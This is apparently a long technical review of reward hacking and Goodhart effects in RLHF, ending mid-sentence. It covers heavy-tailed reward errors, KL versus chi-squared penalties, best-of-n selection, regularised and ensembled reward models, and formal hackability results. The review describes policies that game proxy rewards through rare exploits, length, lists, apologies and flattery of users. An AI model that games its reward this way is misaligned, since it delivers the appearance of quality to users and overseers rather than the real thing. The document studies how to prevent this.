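Rarer outputs give even more measured reward for each nat of distance from the starting policy. Moving a probability of 0.00001 onto outputs with a starting probability of 10⁻²⁰ adds about 0.0003 nats of distance and, with the inverse-square tail, raises the average measured reward by at least 100,000.

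Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that, for every heavy-tailed proxy reward, a policy can raise the average reward by any amount with arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy. They raise the probability of rewards above some threshold t to c/t, which increases the average reward by about c or more. If P is the original probability of exceeding t, the KL divergence is at most about (c/t) log(1/P). For an inverse-square tail, log(1/P) is 2 log t, so the divergence goes to zero as t grows. For an exponential tail, log(1/P) is proportional to t, so the divergence stays roughly constant however large t is.

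If the true utility is light-tailed, a policy with almost no KL divergence from the starting policy must also have almost the same average utility. When reward errors are heavy-tailed, some policies can therefore gain arbitrarily high proxy reward but almost no utility, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, an earlier post on the idea, objected to the word "catastrophic" because the result is no worse than not optimising at all.

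Light-tailed errors that are independent of utility lead to the opposite conclusion. Suppose the proxy is the sum of utility and error, both standard normal. The best policy raises average utility by 1/β, with a divergence of 1/β² nats from the starting policy. Lowering β from 0.5 to 0.25 increases the gain in utility from 2 to 4 and the divergence from 4 to 16 nats. Kwa and colleagues state a general theorem that utility grows without limit as β goes to zero.

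That theorem fails for exponential tails, although its definition of "light-tailed" includes them. If the probability of an error of size x falls off as e⁻ˣ, each extra unit of error adds about one nat of KL divergence. If β is below 1, a policy can increase the objective without limit through error alone, so there is no best policy and no guarantee about utility.

### Which policy training finds

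The theorem on heavy tails shows that bad policies with high scores exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think reward and divergence would more likely grow together, in which case utility could still rise. They are more worried about methods that adjust β to hold the divergence at a fixed target. A policy can then increase its reward by making its rare exploits more extreme, and offset the extra divergence by making its ordinary answers worse. Once the exploits receive huge rewards, the quality of ordinary answers hardly affects the total reward.

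They demonstrated this by treating a reward model as the true utility and adding an artificial heavy-tailed bonus for the word "the" to create the proxy reward. They trained a policy with 1 billion parameters and a KL target of 0.5. Midway through training, it wrote reasonable text with more uses of "the" than usual. Later it wrote little except "the", and the proxy reward passed a billion. Clipping the reward would have prevented this, but clipping has its own risks. For example, it would remove a stock-trading agent's incentive to avoid very large losses.

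Formulas for the best policy also leave out the effects of training. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports runs that periodically reset the penalty's reference policy to the current policy. In theory, k such stages should have the same optimum as a single stage with a penalty coefficient of β/k. The proxy rewards were similar, but the resets led to a significantly higher true reward.

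### The tails of two reward models

Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one, Starling, with 7 billion. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a chatbot. The scores looked roughly normally distributed, except that Starling's scores on random tokens could have come from either a light-tailed or a heavy-tailed distribution.

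Sampling rarely reaches the extremes, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for the chatbot's texts, and the chatbot's probability of writing it was about e⁻¹³⁴⁰. Using it in 1% of answers would produce a divergence of 13.35 nats from the starting chatbot and raise the average reward by about 0.02. Choosing the best of about 1.7 million ordinary answers would produce the same divergence.

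This is evidence against catastrophic Goodhart in these two models. But the measurements are of scores, not errors, and the search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. The result also does not explain the downturn in gold reward that Gao and colleagues found, since light-tailed, independent errors should not cause one. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on utility. OpenAI's reward models may also have had heavier tails than the open ones.

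### How narrowly to select

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) study selection instead of a KL penalty. They keep the options that score in the top fraction on a measure and ask whether the measure and the goal are still correlated among those options. They call the Goodhart effect weak if further selection is useless and strong if it is harmful.

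When the goal value is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error has an exponential tail, stronger selection raises the average goal value until it levels off. With power-law errors, the average rises and then falls back to what it was without selection. This happens because the larger a power-law error has to be to pass the threshold, the more it tends to overshoot. Options with poor goal values need larger errors to pass, so they typically end up further above the threshold than good options do. Among the selected options, those with higher scores therefore tend to be worse.

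From their analysis of power-law errors, they derive a rule of thumb for the smallest fraction it is safe to select:

√(1/ρ² − 1)

where ρ is the correlation between measure and goal before selection. A correlation of 0.9 gives about 48% (the paper has 49%), so it would not justify selecting more narrowly than roughly the top half. A correlation of 0.99 gives 14%, and selecting the top 1% requires 0.99995.

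The rule is too strict for many cases. The theorem behind it concerns very small errors, but when the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.9, the errors' standard deviation is almost half the goal's. If the goal and errors are normally distributed, selecting the top 49% at that correlation improves the average goal by 0.73 standard deviations, and selecting the top 1% improves it by 2.40. The rule is better read as a warning that a high correlation does not make a measure safe to optimise when the tails are unknown.

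El-Mhamdi and Hoang also found a curve they call "double descent". In their numerical calculations with log-normal errors, the average value of the goal rose, fell and then rose above its first peak as selection became narrower. They are unsure how reliable the calculations are. If the second rise is real, it must be temporary, because Kwa and colleagues prove that with such errors the goal returns to its unselected average under extreme selection.

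### When errors depend on quality

Most of these results assume that the error is independent of the true utility. That is hard to defend for a reward model, whose errors are likely to be larger on strange outputs, which are often bad. The assumption also implies that the proxy is the true utility plus noise for every output. But a proxy that rewards length may contain no information about quality once every answer is long.

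Light tails offer much less protection without independence. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which utility is standard normal, and the error is normal with variance 4 when utility lies between −1 and 1 but zero otherwise. The error averages zero at every level of utility. A total above 6 is still over a million times more likely to come from a mediocre option with a large error than from a truly excellent one. As selection becomes more extreme, average utility approaches 1 instead of growing without limit. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but among the mediocre options selection still favours those closest to 1.)

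Optimisation can also be worse than doing nothing when the error depends on the goal value. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) shows that best-of-n can do worse than picking at random, even with normal errors, if the errors vary most among bad outputs. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where the error's tail is heaviest where the goal is worst, and the goal becomes infinitely bad even though the error has the same mean and variance at every goal value.

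Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, analyse two kinds of dependence between the goal and the error. In the first, the two are jointly normal, and optimisation keeps improving the goal even when they are correlated, provided the goal varies more than the error. In the second, the goal is exponentially distributed and the errors follow a power law and tend to be large when the goal is small. Optimisation then drives the goal to zero, its lowest possible value, and does so faster when the error's tail is lighter. The harm from optimisation therefore depends on more than how heavy the error's tail is.

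### A penalty that charges more for rare outputs

One response is to replace the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence, which is half the average, over the starting policy's outputs, of

(new probability/old probability − 1)²

The squared ratio in chi-squared divergence heavily penalises moving probability onto rare outputs. Moving a probability of 0.001 onto outputs of probability 10⁻¹² adds only 0.02 nats to the KL divergence, but about 500,000 to the chi-squared divergence. If the errors have standard deviation s under the starting policy, a policy at chi-squared divergence D can raise the average error by at most s√(2D). The bound does not assume independence, but it is useless if s is infinite, as it is for an inverse-square tail.

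*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) shows that the KL penalty can be too weak even when bounded rewards rule out heavy tails. In its example, a safe answer has a starting probability of one half and a true reward of 0.5. A common but useless answer has a reward of 0, and two rare answers, each with a probability of 0.005, have rewards of 1 and 0. With 100 comparisons, there is about a 13% chance that neither rare answer appears in the data, and the reward model may then confuse the two.

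If it does, their formulas give the KL-penalised policy with β = 0.1 a 60% chance of choosing the bad rare answer. Its average true reward is 0.20, less than the starting policy's 0.26. Adding a chi-squared penalty of the same strength cuts that chance to 3% and raises the true reward to 0.47. Strengthening the KL penalty instead would also help, but the best β gives a true reward of only about 0.42.

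Huang and colleagues tested the idea by modifying direct preference optimisation (DPO). They trained a 1-billion-parameter model to summarise posts and had GPT-4o compare the summaries with a baseline. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each method won.

| β | Passes through the data | Chi-squared and KL | DPO (KL only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
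| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

The modified method is much less sensitive to a weak penalty or long training. But the same β gives a stronger penalty when it also multiplies the chi-squared term, so the two methods in each row are not penalised equally. At their best settings, the two methods' results are too close to tell apart.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a chi-squared penalty on how far a policy departs from the starting policy in how often it visits each situation and takes each action there. It proves a lower bound on the improvement in true reward, given the correlation r between proxy and true reward under the starting policy. According to *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), the penalty strength in this method is the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − r²). The square root is 0.44 when r is 0.9 and still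 0.14 when r is 0.99. In simulated environments known for reward hacking, chi-squared penalties often led to a higher true reward than KL penalties, and the results depended less on the penalty strength.

### When best-of-n helps

Best-of-n has no β, and Gui and colleagues show that its result depends only on how the proxy ranks the outputs. Compressing extreme rewards can protect a KL-penalised policy from a heavy tail, but it doesn't change the result of best-of-n if the ranking stays the same.

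The important factor is how true reward changes with an output's percentile on the proxy. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four cases by whether true reward rises or falls at each end of the proxy ranking.

| Lowest percentiles | Highest percentiles | Effect of increasing n |
|---|---|---|
| Rising | Rising | True reward keeps improving |
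| Rising | Falling | It improves, then declines |
| Falling | Rising | It declines, then improves |
| Falling | Falling | It declines from the start |

They state that for any bounded true reward, the curve changes direction at most once as n grows. This holds if true reward itself changes direction at most once along the ranking, but not in general. Suppose true reward is 0 for the bottom half of the ranking, 1 from there to the 90th percentile, 0 from there to the 99.9th, and 1 above that. Average true reward is then 0.61 at n = 3, about 0.05 at n = 45 and 0.63 at n = 1,000. If the curve can change direction more than once, stopping at the first decline may be too early, and an improvement at small n does not rule out a later collapse.

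Khalaf and colleagues propose choosing n using a sample of outputs with known true rewards. Another option is to fix n and pick among the candidates at random, favouring higher scores without always taking the highest. They tested these methods with small reward models, some trained with 25% label noise. Where true reward rose and then fell, both methods found settings near the peak. In some runs, the proxy was misleading from the start, and the unoptimised policy was best.

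Evidence on how often this happens is mixed. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) scored 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs. Correct answers had higher average scores, but incorrect ones often had a larger variance, which can put more of them among the highest scores. For example, if scores are normally distributed, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 for correct answers and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 for equally common incorrect ones, incorrect answers outnumber correct ones by about 17 to 1 among scores above 4. But Gui and colleagues looked for declines at the top of the ranking in several domains with checkable answers and found few, all in code generation.

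### Do reward models that fit noise have heavy tails?

None of these studies measured the error tails of a reward model trained until it fitted noisy comparisons exactly. The theory of benign overfitting does not settle whether such a model's errors would be heavy-tailed. In regression, the spike in the fitted function at a noisy example is about as tall as the noise in that label, so fitting light-tailed noise need not create heavy-tailed errors.

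Unlike regression, training on comparisons sets no target for the size of a score. The usual training loss on a pair is log(1 + exp(−gap)), where the gap is the preferred output's score minus the other's. The loss never reaches zero, so training on a mislabelled pair keeps pushing the two scores further apart in the wrong direction. Reducing the loss from 0.001 to 0.000001 doubles the gap from 6.9 to 13.8. Longer training can therefore enlarge the errors, but growth this slow would not by itself produce a power-law tail. Extreme scores on outputs unlike any in the comparisons are a more plausible source.

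The tail may also depend on how the policy searches, so a reward model that looks light-tailed on ordinary samples can still give heavy-tailed rewards under optimisation. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) describes attacks that optimise tokens directly against a reward model. Under a KL penalty, the rewards had a heavier tail than a normal distribution, and the gold reward rose and then fell. Rényi penalties, which are closely related to the chi-squared penalty, made the tail lighter and kept the gold reward more stable.

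To test whether fitting label noise makes the tail of the reward error heavier, researchers could train pairs of reward models on the same comparisons, with and without label noise, and stop some before they fit every label. They could then measure each model's errors against a gold reward on outputs from both the starting policy and the optimised one. If fitting the noise does make the tail heavier, early stopping would make a KL penalty more reliable even where it barely changed held-out accuracy.

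## Reward models trained with regularisation

The forum commenter proposed regularising the reward model itself, and researchers have tried several ways of doing so since 2023. They typically train one reward model without regularisation and another with it, optimise the same policy against each, and compare the results using a gold reward or a stronger language model as judge. The models in these experiments had at most 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and the researchers who proposed the methods ran most of the comparisons.

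### Stopping early and softening labels

Developers often train a reward model for a single pass through the comparisons, because its loss on held-out comparisons can rise after that. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, explain the problem with three possible answers whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. Annotators compare the first answer with the second 1,000 times, but with the third only once. In the standard Bradley–Terry model, the probability that someone prefers A to B is

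1 / (1 + exp(reward of B − reward of A))

The third answer therefore has a 27% chance of winning its only comparison. If it wins, the training loss keeps falling however far its score rises above the first answer's. A policy optimised against these scores will choose the third answer, whose true reward is zero.

Stopping training early prevents this. If all scores start equal, one training step gives each answer a score proportional to its wins minus its losses. The first answer has about 460 more wins than losses and the third has at most one, so the first stays well ahead. But this rule favours answers that annotators compared often. An answer that won 60 of 100 comparisons would outrank one that won 10 out of 10.

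Iterative data smoothing is meant to allow longer training without this kind of overfitting. After each pass, it replaces every label with a mixture:

new label = (1 − w) × old label + w × the model's predicted probability

In the language-model experiments, w was 0.7. Suppose a label of 1 records that A beat B. If the model gives A a 60% chance of winning, the new label is 0.72. If the model has learned from similar comparisons that A wins only 20% of the time, the new label is 0.44, which slightly favours B. For rarely compared pairs, the labels drift towards one half before the scores have moved far, while for frequently compared pairs the scores change first. The timing still matters, because an idealised version of the method comes to rest only when both answers have the same reward.

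Zhu and colleagues trained reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on comparisons labelled by a 6-billion-parameter gold model. Ordinary training began to overfit after one or two passes, but with smoothing the held-out loss kept falling. They then optimised a small policy against the checkpoint of each reward model with the lowest held-out loss. The gold reward started to fall within a few thousand steps with ordinary training, but continued to rise with smoothing. Stopping early had therefore not been enough to prevent overoptimisation with ordinary training. They plot these results but do not quantify the gain from smoothing.

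Label smoothing is simpler and makes every label slightly less certain from the start. *RRPO* (2025) applies it, along with two other regularisers, to a reward model that recognises emotions in speech. With K classes and a smoothing strength of ε, each label y becomes (1 − ε)y + ε/K. For a comparison between two outputs with ε = 0.1, the targets are 0.95 and 0.05 instead of 1 and 0. The loss is then lowest when the scores differ by log 19, about 2.9, so training no longer pushes them apart indefinitely.

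Lower confidence does not necessarily make a reward model harder to game. If label smoothing halved every score, best-of-n would still choose the same outputs. Under a KL penalty, halving the scores would change the best policy in the same way as doubling the penalty weight. Smoothing can do more than this only if it changes some scores relative to others.

### Keeping the original language model's features

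Developers usually build a reward model from a language model by replacing its output layer with a new one that produces a score. The new layer starts with random weights, so training it can distort useful features that the language model had already learned. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, kept the original output layer alongside the new one and minimised

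(1 − a) × comparison loss + a × text-generation loss

In the most reliable version, the second term rewards the model for still being able to write the preferred answers. This favours solutions that preserve the features the language model started with, but it does not reduce the number of parameters or require the scores to be smooth.

The table gives percentage accuracy on RewardBench, a collection of comparisons from sources other than the training data. The reward models had 2 billion or 7 billion parameters.

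| Training method | 2B, 40,000 comparisons | 2B, 400,000 | 7B, 40,000 | 7B, 400,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.5 | 68.2 | 68.2 | 76.3 |
| Label smoothing | 61.1 | 70.6 | 72.1 | 76.3 |
| Ensemble of three models | 65.2 | 71.0 | 69.3 | 76.6 |
| Text-generation term | 69.5 | 71.5 | 78.3 | 79.5 |

Label smoothing helped in two settings, hurt in one and made no difference in the fourth. Where it helped most, it raised accuracy on reasoning from 57.9% to 79.7% but lowered accuracy on safety from 74.7% to 67.5%. The text-generation term helped in all four settings, especially when there were few comparisons.

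For the 2-billion-parameter model with 400,000 comparisons, the regularisation term raised accuracy by only 1.1 percentage points on held-out data from the training source, but by 6.4 points on another set of comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Testing only on the training source would have missed most of the benefit. Keeping the original features fixed was too restrictive, and lowered accuracy on the training source from 72.1% to 63.8%.

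Yang and colleagues also optimised against these reward models, after training them on 20,000 comparisons labelled by a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In best-of-n sampling with n up to 405, the regularised 7-billion-parameter reward model raised the gold score by 1.5, compared with 0.5 for the ordinary one. In reinforcement learning, the gold score soon began to fall with the ordinary reward models but kept rising with the regularised ones.

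When 25% of the labels were wrong, most of the other methods overoptimised more severely, but the regularised reward model still reached a gold score above 1.0, with no significant decline. However, the gold model was a version of Mistral 7B, as were the 7-billion-parameter proxies, so preserving Mistral's original features may have kept the proxy unusually close to this gold model.

### Compressing what the reward model knows

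The most literal test of compression is an information bottleneck. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, trained a reward model that summarises each answer as a list of numbers, adds random noise to them, and computes the score from the result. Training maximises

log-probability of the observed preferences − b × KL divergence of the noisy summary from a standard normal distribution

where b sets the strength of the compression. For one number with mean m and variance v, the KL divergence is ½(m² + v − 1 − log v). If m is 0 and v is 1 for every answer, the number costs nothing and carries no information. A number with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.1 costs about 3.8 nats. Training therefore tends to keep a feature only if it improves the prediction of preferences by enough to justify its cost.

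In simulations with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, optimising against an ordinary reward model raised the proxy reward but eventually lowered the gold reward, particularly when 25% of the labels were wrong. With the bottleneck, both rewards kept rising whether the labels were noisy or clean, so the benefit was not limited to avoiding label noise. Using noisy labels and proxies with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, Miao and colleagues found that adding the bottleneck improved the final gold reward more than enlarging the proxy did, and that larger proxies with the bottleneck did better still.

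They also trained on real human comparisons and had GPT-4 judge the resulting policies. On prompts about helpfulness, the policy trained with InfoRM won 54.5% of comparisons against one trained with an ordinary reward model and lost 12.0%, with the rest tied. Against one trained with an ensemble, it won 43.1% and lost 23.8%.

The successor paper, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025), repeated the tests with four newer sets of models. The next table compares InfoRM without a KL penalty to an ordinary reward model with one. It gives the percentages of answers on which InfoRM won or lost, according to GPT-4.

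| Language model | Helpfulness, won | Helpfulness, lost | Harmlessness, won | Harmlessness, lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 64.4 | 9.9 | 34.9 | 28.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 70.5 | 9.1 | 37.6 | 32.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.1 | 14.7 | 29.7 | 37.8 |
| Llama3-8B | 63.1 | 12.1 | 25.1 | 27.3 |

InfoRM was much better on helpfulness, but on harmlessness it did slightly worse with two of the four models. So compressing the reward model had little advantage over restricting the policy when it came to harmlessness.

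The 2025 paper adds a penalty on each answer's distance from the starting policy's answers, measured in the bottleneck's summary. The distance is scaled by how much the starting answers vary in each direction, so a shift of 1 counts as 10 where their standard deviation is 0.1. Answers that GPT-4 identified as reward hacking tended to be far from the others in this space, but not in an ordinary reward model's. With the new penalty, InfoRM won 33.9% of the harmlessness comparisons for Qwen2.5-7B and lost 27.1%. The best results came from using the bottleneck both in the reward model and to restrict the policy.

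### Averaging several reward models

An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models. It has more parameters than any one of them, but it regularises the score because a mistake made by only one model has less influence. Averaging networks also reduced the double-descent peak in image classifiers and late overfitting in language models.

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data, varying only the random initialisation of the output layer and the order of the examples. They tested three ways to combine the models' scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

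Suppose four members of an ensemble give an answer a score of 1 and the fifth mistakenly gives it 11. The mean is 3, so the answer ranks above one that every member scores at 2. The minimum is 1, and the mean minus half the variance of 16 is −5. Taking the minimum or subtracting the variance penalises answers on which the members disagree.

With reward models of 44 million parameters and n up to 12,500, all three rules improved the final gold score of best-of-n over a single model by up to about 30%, and by up to about 75% when 25% of the labels were wrong. The mean still led to overoptimisation when the labels were noisy, but the two cautious rules did not. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules needed a small KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent overoptimisation. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably reduced the final gold score.

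Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested ensembles on human comparisons and reached a less favourable conclusion. They pretrained five language models with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. All 25 had similar accuracy on held-out comparisons, but they differed widely in which outputs they scored highest, and those are the outputs that optimisation selects. When two reward models with different pretraining ranked the same 16 summaries or chatbot replies, their top choices differed more than half the time.

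Ensembles whose members had different pretraining did best. In best-of-n selection of summaries, the win rate over the starting policy was 85.3% for a single 3-billion-parameter reward model, 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 90% for one with different pretraining. A larger reward model trained on the same comparisons judged the summaries. A separate language model that had not seen those comparisons detected more reward hacking, so the first judge probably shared some of the ensemble's errors.

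Combining the scores of the reward models in an ensemble did not remove errors that all of them made. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a chatbot for helpfulness, the share of answers formatted as lists rose from about 8% in the comparison data to roughly 50%. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source. Training for factual accuracy instead made summaries shorter, with fewer numbers. All the reward models scored these changes as improvements.

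Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove a matching result. As an ensemble of reward models grows, the policy's true reward approaches what it would be if the policy were optimised against the average of all the reward models the training procedure might produce. If that average equals the true reward, the ensemble removes the harm from proxy errors, but if the reward models share a bias, the ensemble converges to the biased reward.

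Suppose the KL penalty weight is 0.1 and one of five ensemble members overrates an answer by 0.5. Averaging cuts the error to 0.1, so the answer's relative probability rises by a factor of 2.7 instead of 148. If all five members make the same mistake, averaging does not help. The theorem is less useful for deciding how many members are enough. Its worst-case error bound is of order 1/√k for k members, but for rewards between −1 and 1 and the same penalty weight, the constant multiplying 1/√k can be about 5 billion.

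### When the simplest feature is the wrong one

Reward models can share errors because they learn the same easy features. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) demonstrated neural networks' preference for such features with images that combined a handwritten digit and a photograph. One class always paired a 0 with a car and the other paired a 1 with a truck, so either half of the image was enough to identify the class.

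The networks classified these images almost perfectly. Shuffling the digits between test images reduced accuracy to about the level of guessing, but shuffling the photographs made almost no difference. The networks had relied on the digits, which are easier to tell apart, and ignored the photographs, which were equally reliable. Shah and colleagues also found that ensembles and adversarial training could fail to correct this.

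Length and list formatting are simple features that a reward model can detect without judging whether an answer is correct. Agreeing with the user is another easy way to win approval, as happened with the withdrawn GPT-4o update. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

Wang and colleagues argue that such features result from compression. Training reduces many human values to a single score, which still reflects easily measured features such as verbosity and deference. A policy can then increase these features more easily than it can improve its answers. On this account, compressing a reward model further could make it easier to game. They offer this as a hypothesis, and the InfoRM simulations are evidence that compression can also help.

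The two views are compatible, because an information bottleneck removes whatever does not help to predict the labels. Miao and colleagues expect this to remove spurious features such as length, and it should if length has no consistent relationship with the labels. But if annotators tend to choose longer answers, length helps to predict the labels and takes only one number to record. The objective does not account for the fact that people did not want length for its own sake.

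An ordinary penalty on weights can increase a reward model's reliance on a shortcut. In ridge regression with uncorrelated features, the penalty leaves a share q/(q + c) of each fitted weight, where q measures how much the feature varies in the training data and c is the strength of the penalty. Suppose q is 100 for answer length and 1 for a subtle sign of accuracy. If c is 4, the penalty keeps 96% of the weight on length but only 20% of the weight on accuracy, so length has almost five times as much influence relative to accuracy as it would without the penalty. The penalty may still improve predictions on ordinary answers if the weight on accuracy was mostly noise, but it increases the policy's incentive to write long answers.

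The alternative is to identify the shortcut and remove it. In *ODIN* (2024), Chen and co-authors trained a reward model with two output layers that share features, one trained to correlate with length and the other to be uncorrelated with it. They discarded the first layer before optimising the policy. This almost eliminated the correlation between reward and length. The repair method in the *HARVE* benchmark also targets particular flaws, by removing a few directions from the final layer.

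Such methods require someone to know about the shortcut, because the comparisons do not contain the information that length should not count. They can also remove something useful, since a longer answer is sometimes better because it contains more of what the user needs. If the policy can no longer gain from length, it may learn to increase its reward with lists or apologies instead.

### Sorting the gains

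The ensemble experiments come closest to separating the effect of fitting less noise from that of scoring more cautiously. The larger improvement with noisy labels suggests that averaging reduces the harm from fitting noise, although a percentage gain also looks larger when the single model does worse. The 30% improvement with clean labels must have another source, such as errors that depend on the random seed. With noisy labels, the mean and the cautious rules used the same five reward models and differed only in how they treated disagreement, so the cautious rules did better because they gave lower scores to outputs the models disagreed on. InfoRM's distance penalty works in a similar way, but it lowers the reward for unfamiliar answers whether or not they are bad.

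The text-generation term probably works differently. It improved accuracy most on unfamiliar comparisons, so it seems to make the scores there more accurate rather than just lower. Iterative data smoothing is harder to classify because it both weakens the influence of noisy labels and keeps scores close together for rarely compared answers. Zhu and colleagues attribute overoptimisation in their examples to the variance of the comparison data, but accept that bias may also contribute. None of these methods reliably removes errors that the labels consistently support, but penalties on a named shortcut help with those.

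No published study appears to have varied reward-model size and label noise together across the interpolation threshold. Coste and colleagues compared three sizes with 25% wrong labels. Even their smallest reward model had about 150 parameters for each of its 46,000 prompts, so all three may have been past the threshold. The size comparison in *InfoRM* also used a single noise level.

A simpler experiment could cross the threshold on purpose. Liu, Shi and Sun write in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* that training a linear output layer on fixed features amounts to logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features. Some widely used 7-billion-parameter language models provide 4,096 features. Thomas Cover showed that a linear rule with p features can typically fit random labels on up to about 2p examples, which is about 8,200 comparisons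 here. The limit is higher if the labels are partly predictable.

Researchers could keep the comparisons fixed while varying the number of features and the noise level, then optimise the same policy against each reward model. This would test whether the reward models with the worst held-out error are also the easiest to game.

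## When leaving terms out of a reward invites gaming and when it prevents it

Simplifying a hand-written reward rule means leaving out things that matter or treating things of different value as equal. How much harm this allows depends on what the missing terms are worth and which policies the optimiser can choose from.

### Two rooms to clean

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare policies by their average total reward. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if some available change of policy raises the proxy total and lowers the true total, and unhackable otherwise.

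They reserve the word "simplification" for a proxy that removes distinctions between policies and does nothing else:

- If one policy is truly better than another, its proxy total is at least as high.
- If two policies are truly equal, their proxy totals are equal too.
- At least one pair of policies has equal proxy totals but different true totals.

The paper's example is a cleaning robot. In a two-room version, a clean attic is worth 1 and a clean kitchen is worth 1.5. The table lists each policy's true reward and its reward under two proxies that each omit one room.

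| Rooms cleaned | True reward | Proxy without the kitchen | Proxy without the attic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attic only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Kitchen only | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Both | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

Omitting the kitchen from the proxy reverses one of the six comparisons between policies. Cleaning only the kitchen is better than cleaning only the attic but scores lower on the proxy, so a robot with time for one room would choose the wrong one.

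The reversal disappears if the robot cannot clean only the kitchen, for example because it starts in the attic and always cleans it first. The three remaining policies have true rewards of 0, 1 and 2.5 and proxy rewards of 0, 1 and 1, so the proxy is a simplification. The robot gains no proxy reward by going on to clean the kitchen, but increasing the proxy reward can never lower the true reward.

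Omitting the attic is safe even with all four policies, because the attic is worth less than the kitchen. In tasks like this one, Skalse and colleagues find that omitting terms is roughly safe as long as the omitted terms are worth no more in total than the least valuable one kept. With three equally valuable rooms, a designer can safely omit one but not two.

Ignoring differences in value can fail in the same way. If three rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives the same reward for cleaning each room is unhackable. If the third room is worth 3 instead, the proxy gives more reward for cleaning the first two rooms than for cleaning only the third, even though the first two are worth only 2.5 together.

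### Why almost no proxy is safe for every policy

The safe proxy in the table is no longer safe if the robot can clean each room with any probability. Suppose it becomes 20 percentage points less likely to clean the attic and 10 points more likely to clean the kitchen. The proxy without the attic rises by 0.15, but the true reward falls by 0.05.

This happens because a policy's total reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation. If two rewards weight these frequencies differently enough to rank some policies differently, some small change in behaviour raises one total and lowers the other. An optimiser can make that change if it can adjust its behaviour slightly in every direction.

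Skalse and colleagues prove a general version for all stationary policies, whose action probabilities depend only on the current situation. Over this set, an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does, or be useless because one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score. There is therefore no useful simplification of the true reward. Considering only policies that score almost as high as possible on the proxy, or only almost deterministic ones, does not help, because both sets still leave room for small changes in every direction.

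Even a pass/fail proxy fails this test. Suppose three outcomes are worth 0, 4 and 10, and the proxy scores them 0, 1 and 1. A 50/50 gamble between the worst and best outcomes is worth 5 on average, more than a certain 4, but its average proxy score is only 0.5, while the certain 4 scores 1.

The result is more favourable for a finite set of policies, such as all the deterministic policies in a finite environment. Except in degenerate cases, such as a choice between only two policies, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither useless nor equivalent to the true reward. Simplifications are harder to find, because a designer cannot remove just any distinction. Skalse and colleagues give an example with two situations, two actions and a particular ordering of the four deterministic policies. A reward can make the two worst policies equal while keeping the rest of the order, but no reward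 can do this for the middle two.

They conclude that a reward for a narrow task will always be hackable with respect to people's broader values, and that safety must come from limiting the policies or the optimisation. They accept that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts the loss of 0.05 above as a failure, although a robot that maximised that proxy would always clean the more valuable room. It also counts cases where useful behaviour scores badly on the proxy, even if that behaviour is so complicated that training would be unlikely to find it.

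Optimising a hackable proxy could do harm, but experiments are needed to establish how often it does. Skalse and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which Pan and co-authors hand-wrote imperfect proxies for nine settings and found reward hacking in five.

### Goals that compete for the same resources

An omitted term is more dangerous when the optimiser can gain by sacrificing what the term would have measured. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a person who cares about several attributes of the world but includes only some of them in the objective. The person wants more of every attribute, but all of them draw on limited resources.

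Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure.

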